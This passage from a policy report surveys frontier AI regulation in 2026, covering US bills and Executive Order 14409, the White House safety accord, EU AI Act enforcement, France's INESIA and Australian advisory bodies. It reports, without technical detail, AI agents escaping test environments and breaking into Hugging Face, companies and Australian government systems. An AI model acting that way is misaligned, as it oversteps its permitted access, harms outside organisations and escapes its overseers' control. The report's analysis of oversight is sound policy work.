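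S 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bypass the office and have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Developers that refused to take part could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran focuses on emergencies. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time and the model still runs on computers its developer controls.

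| Proposal | Main body responsible | Force on developers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | The existing office, under a new name | None | Through House committee, 25 June 2026 |
| S 3952 (Young and Cantwell) | The existing office | Voluntary standards | Before the Senate |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with outside testers and auditors | Mandatory, penalties undecided | Principles only, 7 October |
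| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Commerce Department | Must publish risk frameworks | No floor vote by mid-September |
| S 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Mandatory testing, with fines | Sponsors requested a vote in September |
| Lieu and Moran | Department of Homeland Security | Kill switch and shutdown orders | Seeking support in September |
| Thune and Klobuchar | Not yet public | Not yet public | Still in negotiation in mid-September |

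John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, is writing the last of these with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His position gives the bill the best chance of reaching a vote, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he doubted it would make any progress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess for the November elections. Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

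Obernolte's bill has the easiest path, since it costs little and requires nothing of companies. Bills that would impose binding requirements on developers also need a president willing to sign them, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Time is short as well, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

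## The United States in 2026: classified tests and voluntary commitments

While those bills waited in Congress, the White House made its own policy on frontier AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered security officials to write classified tests of how well AI models can hack. In September six companies promised him that they would monitor their own systems and hire outside auditors. Neither measure gives the government power over a developer, but both were a marked change for an administration whose vice president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" the year before.

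### Why the administration began testing

In April Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Such a warning from a company about its own product may also be advertising. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

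Anthropic made that decision alone, and a competitor with a similar model might have chosen to sell it. Defenders also had only a short head start. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

The Trump administration wanted to promote AI, and hacking was probably the easiest AI risk for it to acknowledge. Testers can show officials a model breaking into a network, which is more persuasive than an argument about what future systems might do. A large attack could also damage the AI industry, and the government wanted to use the same models for its own defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's order treats AI as both a strategic asset and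 a new means of attack.

Even so, Trump nearly dropped the idea. He had planned to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but cancelled because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and did not want to endanger that lead. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, was among those who objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 2 June, without a ceremony, Trump signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. This version was friendlier to business,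 as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) begins with cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of essential services could coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the new models where appropriate.

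The testing scheme starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's hacking ability. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop it and set a threshold. If the benchmark resembled AISI's simulated networks, for example, the threshold might be completing a 32-step attack without help. The real tasks and threshold are secret, but a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would cross the threshold.

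The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but need not follow their advice. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires the scheme's designers to consult the commerce secretary, whom the White House added after the May draft.

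The developer of a covered model may next give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts this period back from the date when other trusted partners receive the model, not from public release as Newsday (2026) describes, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is short for testers. AISI spent two weeks on the tools around a single model, which would take up about half of the American window. Results on the last day would leave no time for fixes unless the developer chose to wait.

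Finally, the developer and the government select the trusted partners, which receive the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. For example, a bank's engineers could use it to find and fix flaws in the bank's software before criminals had an equally good tool. Project Glasswing worked similarly, except that Anthropic ran it. The order does not say how long this stage should last or what happens if testers find a model alarming.

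Under the order, none of this can be read as authorising a mandatory licence. PPC Land calls the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the Biden order Trump had revoked, since both were meant to show the government powerful models before their public release. The legal designs are almost opposites, however. Biden's order required developers to report their test results but gave government testers no right to the model, whereas under Trump's order testers can get the model itself, but only if the developer agrees. Trump's scheme is also narrower because its benchmark covers only hacking. Officials could therefore clear a model without testing it on biology, even if it gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen.

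CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with developers, and the 2025 Action Plan had tasked it with evaluating their models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, therefore slightly overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order differed from the earlier work in that security agencies would run the tests and the president himself had ordered them.

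### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark misses an ability, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. AISI's own tests show how easily a benchmark can miss one. The objection slightly overstates the director's control, since three departments jointly develop the benchmark. But under the order, the director decides whether a model meets the standard, and the other officials can only advise.

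As a remedy, the Federation proposes that independent assessors examine the standards. The Defense Department would choose them from the federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

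This would help with technical mistakes but less with political pressure, because the centres depend on Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. An extra reviewer would also take time, but could examine the benchmark before any model arrived, without using up the 30 days. The public would still not see any of the results.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order has none, so a utility that officials turn down cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked connections. Early access has commercial as well as safety benefits, and favouritism is hard to detect without published criteria.

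The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it breaks into foreign systems as part of its intelligence work and a model that finds weaknesses well could help with that. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives but leaves the details to the framework. In August the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency may only want to test them thoroughly, but outsiders would need to see the limits on use to be sure.

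### The summer breaches and an unpublished framework

In July, while officials were writing the tests, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and by mid-September it had reported a fourth case. Meta disclosed an incident of its own in August. OpenAI's agents also breached Australian government systems.

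Trump's order was a poor fit for these events. It mainly targets criminals and foreign attackers, and it directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Here the developers' own tests went wrong, apparently without anyone intending to attack an outsider. The order's review also comes at the wrong time, shortly before a model goes to partners. These agents did their damage during evaluation, as AISI's agents did the same month.

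Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official announced on 3 August that the voluntary testing framework was final. The announcement came two days after the order's 60-day deadline, although the breaches made it look like a response to them. The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the details of the tests at the White House the week before, and officials had invited Anthropic to a meeting the day after the announcement.

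The White House then did not publish the framework, and the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on early access to many of the same models.

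Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the order expressly creates no licence. Companies have reasons to worry about refusing a test. The government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026 and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. It is also a large customer, and TechTarget doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for firms that want federal contracts. No public evidence shows that officials have punished a developer for refusing. But if officials can delay a release by other means, developers have the disadvantages of a licence without its usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal.

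### The accord of 29 September

The companies made their own promises eight weeks after the framework, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the testing plan at Bletchley in 2023.

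The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
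2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

These promises cover more than Trump's order. They include biology and chemistry, and they start during training, so they could have applied to the summer's breaches. They also cover part of the loss-of-control problem, which CAISSI's mandate does not list, by mentioning alignment and unintended access.

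Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves room for later laws or regulations. Its supporters disagreed publicly about how much it settled. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who did not sign, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

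The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
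| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) |

The companies set a date for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits, which is harder. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards. That could work well if the auditors help the companies see what is missing, but an auditor who helps write a standard should not later judge the company against it.

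Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same problem of independence. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that hired a demanding evaluator and gave it full access would keep its promise, but so would one that paid a friendly firm to examine a few safe topics. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from accreditation rules, but the gap is real. Developers could fill much of it by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the auditor's other business with them.

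### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force works as a coordinating office. It brings officials together, advises the president and can negotiate dates with companies, but it cannot give companies orders. Because an intelligence chief leads it, it will probably treat AI mainly as a national security matter.

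The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Its members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
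- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

The third subject is the most interesting because it could lead to a formal report to the president on loss of control. But the heading is vague enough that the advisers could write only about liability for bad chatbot advice. The timing is more helpful to the Force. If the companies' boards meet by the end of January, its members will have about two weeks to learn what the reviews found before their own period ends. If the companies agree to share those findings, the members would have some evidence on whether voluntary controls work.

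### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the test questions themselves secret, and AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. A list of the flaws a model had found would help any attacker who read it before the owners fixed them. Foreign governments would also like to know which attacks American testers can detect.

Little of this applies to the framework itself. In its letter, ARI accepts that the government may withhold some parts and asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Publishing which companies take part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model crosses the threshold would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack. Publication would help smaller developers, who otherwise have to guess at rules their largest competitors have discussed with officials. It would also help members of Congress, who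 are drafting laws on frontier AI without access to the government's own scheme.

CAISI's published July assessments of two Chinese models, which covered their hacking ability, also weaken the administration's case for secrecy. If such results are safe to publish for a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, it is hard to see why every result for an American model must stay secret. There is a reason to withhold results for an unreleased model, because its developer may still be fixing it, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale.

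Secrecy also means that the public has to take official reassurance on trust. After the December meeting, the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The assessment may well be right, but a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this year would still want to see the reasoning.

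### Whether companies can police themselves

Companies have some advantages in inspecting their own models. Their staff can monitor a model throughout training and change a control in an afternoon, while government testers have at most 30 days with a model. The accord also commits the six companies to meet regularly about standards, so that they can learn from one another's mistakes. A statute that specified today's tests could be out of date within months. Trump's worry about China also gives the administration a reason to avoid delay, though an incident that frightened the public away from AI would slow the American industry too.

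The record of 2026 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. On the day of the accord, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, someone at OpenAI had noticed the danger, but the executives failed to act. More monitoring by an internal team would not have solved that problem, but a board committee that heard from the team directly might have, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

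The sums involved make that difficult. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus for investors, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But a committee that stops a release suffers the consequences at once, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who never learn that they were in danger. Such externalities, which a moral obligation does not remove, are the usual argument for law.

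Publishing results would be the easier improvement. The White House could publish the framework without its secret annexes, and the six companies could release summaries of their audits, without a vote in Congress. Customers, insurers and journalists could then compare developers, which would reward the careful ones somewhat. But publicity only works on companies that value their reputation, and it does nothing about developers that never signed.

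Enforcement would reach those developers, but it needs a standard to enforce, and so far each signatory will write its own. If the companies published the minimum standards due on 31 January, these could become a first draft of a common rule. A law could require companies to be audited, show the report to the government and correct serious faults, without requiring officials to choose the tests or approve each release. This would be a modest demand, since the companies have already promised most of it, and it would still apply if one of them changed its mind.

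## The European Union: an office with legal powers over developers

The European Union has imposed binding duties on frontier developers, including the American companies that sell in its market. The AI Act, a regulation of 13 June 2024, lets the EU's executive, the European Commission, demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw models, and fine them. The Commission does this work through its AI Office. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

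### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. A program that sorts job applications would face strict rules because it could harm applicants, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models don't fit this scheme because the same model can do both jobs. The first draft didn't cover them, and *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

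Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control.

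AISI and CAISI test models with a developer's permission. The AI Office can also test models, but it is mainly a regulator, and it is barely separate from the Commission. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission therefore both decides whether to fine American developers and negotiates trade with the United States. The Act's first article aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote the uptake of AI, so the Office has to pursue both aims.

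### From a training run to an order

Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and will train it on 20 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing required is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model is over the line, though it would have been well under the 10²⁶ in Biden's order. South Korea's law also uses a compute threshold. The developer then faces these steps:

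1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. A developer that has planned its training run may know this long before the model is finished.

2. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.

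3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. *GPAI models* quotes this duty and those in the previous step from Article 55.

4. The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91.

5. It can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and require access to do so. British MPs want their government to have a similar right.

6. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under Article 93.

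The Commission can impose a fine without completing every step. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to a model. A developer that gives misleading answers can therefore be fined even if its model is harmless. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

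The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer in the example had a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine would be €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast, as the leading developers are. For such a company, an order to withdraw its best model from the EU could cost more than the fine.

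### What the threshold misses

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is a poorer guide to danger. AISI found that a small model with special training rivalled much larger ones at persuasion. The Commission can therefore designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The criteria include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman. A developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

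The threshold also depends on providers calculating their compute honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission can already demand the records, so it mostly lacks staff who can tell whether the records are accurate.

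### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how much testing is enough. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

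Meta still has to obey the Act. A developer that does not sign the Code must show in some other way that it meets its duties. Unlike the White House accord, the Code is backed by law, so a signatory that withdrew would still have to explain to the Commission how it meets those duties.

### Sixty experts who can raise an alert

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Its members advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models.

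The panel can also issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be classified as having systemic risk. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which its developer did not have to notify anyone about, might turn out to be as good at hacking as the largest models. If the panel set out the evidence in an alert, the Commission could designate the model under Article 51 (reproduced in RGPD's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The developer would then have the same duties as the makers of the largest models.

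The law provides for the panel's alerts, whereas Britain's AI Council could only publish recommendations. But the Commission decides how to respond to an alert and may do nothing. The panel cannot order a company to hand over a model, so its evidence will come mostly from published research and what the AI Office shares. Its alerts are most likely to be useful for open-weight models, which panel members can download and test themselves.

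### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the last weeks of that year. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. GovAI records that OpenAI did notify the European authorities. If both accounts are right, the authorities received the notice after the blog post was published.

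The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office.

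The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The two companies had volunteered documents that the Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

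In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its powers against the two companies. A careful start is reasonable, because losing the first case in court would weaken every later one. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for firm use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months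 were "likely to set the tone for years", and four months have already passed.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission's main legal problem is that the agents escaped during tests. According to the text in AGORA, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Legal experts disagree about whether the law covers such escapes, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

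The Commission could argue that the exemption ends once a model is on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI already offered Sol in the EU, it would be hard to describe a later test of the same model as pre-release work. The outcome may therefore depend on exact versions and dates, and the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

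People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted this second argument, the Commission could act on models that a company had not yet released. The Act's exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase is a weak basis for a case because the law defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack a real company.

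The reporting duty has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in may not qualify if the victim repairs the damage within days, although a theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights. If the Commission's arguments fail, it will have strong powers over models on sale but very few over the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened. Legislators would have to amend the Act to change that.

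### Who does the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The official did not say how many are technical specialists, but the safety team is the closest match. Stan gives a similar figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. AISI, which does no enforcement work, has over 100 technical staff.

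The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, describes the expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with those posts the Office would be small for its task. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

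Outside help makes up part of the difference. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. An engineer who reports a skipped test could save investigators months of reading. The Office would still need staff to follow up the report, and Touzet wants it to focus its staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

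### What simplification changed

While the Office prepared to enforce the Act, legislators were loosening other parts of it. The Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law on 8 July 2026. According to its preamble, compliance had been more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the single point of contact.

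| Subject | Original Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own | Rules from August 2026 | Rules from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Rules from August 2027 | Rules from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Systems that make sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
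| Requests, evaluations and orders for general-purpose models | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

"High-risk" here refers to sensitive uses such as hiring, so the delays do not apply to the frontier rules. The omnibus expanded the AI Office's duties by giving it sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Office will therefore supervise OpenAI's chatbot as well as the model underneath. This makes sense, because one regulator can see how a fault in a model affects the product. But it could also draw staff away from catastrophic risk, since a popular chatbot will probably generate many more complaints than a rare but severe danger.

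### The cost to European industry

Critics object that such rules slow innovation and leave Europe further behind. The American government opposes international AI regulation on these grounds, and it has also threatened the EU. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Developers could also release their best models late in Europe or not at all, which would leave banks and hospitals waiting for tools that find flaws in their software.

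Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replies that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The November open letter likewise argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. Both claims may be true, but they are hard to test because nobody can count the customers who would have stayed away without the law.

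A stronger reply is that few companies carry the heavier duties. A Spanish firm that builds a booking assistant on an American model does not have to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because that duty falls on the model's developer. Much of the burden that the omnibus eased came from the rules on high-risk uses, which legislators could ease without touching the frontier rules. The objection has more force for small European developers, because a fine at the €15 million ceiling could cost them a far larger share of their sales than the 3% that OpenAI risks. The Commission can set a lower fine, and should do so for small firms that make honest mistakes.

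The EU is also seeking rules that would apply to its competitors. It supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

### France's INESIA

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and several of the worst frontier risks fall partly under that heading. France announced its own institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The institute is called INESIA, from the French for National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence. The government did not set up a new legal entity or a new laboratory. INESIA brings together four existing bodies:

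- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a public research institute for computing
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital services

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Security officials therefore share control of INESIA with officials who promote industry.

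This arrangement let France start with people who already knew how to break into a network or validate a measurement, whereas Britain had to recruit most of its frontier researchers from outside government. But INESIA's specialists also work for their own agencies. If ANSSI faces a wave of attacks on French hospitals, its best engineers will probably leave a model evaluation unfinished to respond.

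INESIA cannot make a developer hand over a model, so France relies on the Commission for that. The Commission has a small safety team and could use French testers. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. INESIA and the Commission would need to agree on who tests what. Mistral AI is French, and its rivals might not trust INESIA's verdict on its models or their own, because the French economy ministry helps to steer the institute.

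## Australia and Canada: advisory bodies and small institutes

Australia and Canada have less leverage over AI developers than the European Union, whose market of 27 countries few developers would give up. Both countries have much smaller markets and no company at the frontier, although Canada has Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Both governments sought expert advice, proposed binding rules that never became law, and then each set up a small institute. Australia began considering a law again in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered a government health portal.

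### Australia's experts and guardrails

Australia started with a temporary advisory body, the AI Expert Group. Its specialists in law, ethics and technology first met on 2 February 2024 and were due to finish on 30 June, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New expert group will help guide future safe and responsible AI Australia*. In *New artificial intelligence expert group*, Husic, the minister who set it up, asked for advice on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for "guardrails" on high-risk uses of AI.

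Five months was enough time to comment on a proposal but not to follow the technology, so the 2024–25 budget funded a permanent body to give ministers independent advice from civil society, industry and universities. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) quotes a budget figure of A$21.6 million, but this also covered the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, so it doesn't show how much the government meant to spend on advice.

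In September 2024 Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails. New Kerala reports that they included risk-management plans and a way for people to challenge automated decisions. The Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment* describes their purpose as ensuring testing, transparency and accountability for high-risk AI. Most of the guardrails would have protected individuals, such as someone whom a program had wrongly refused a loan. But Husic's consultation paper also proposed applying them to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all the uses of such models. That would have put binding duties on American frontier developers.

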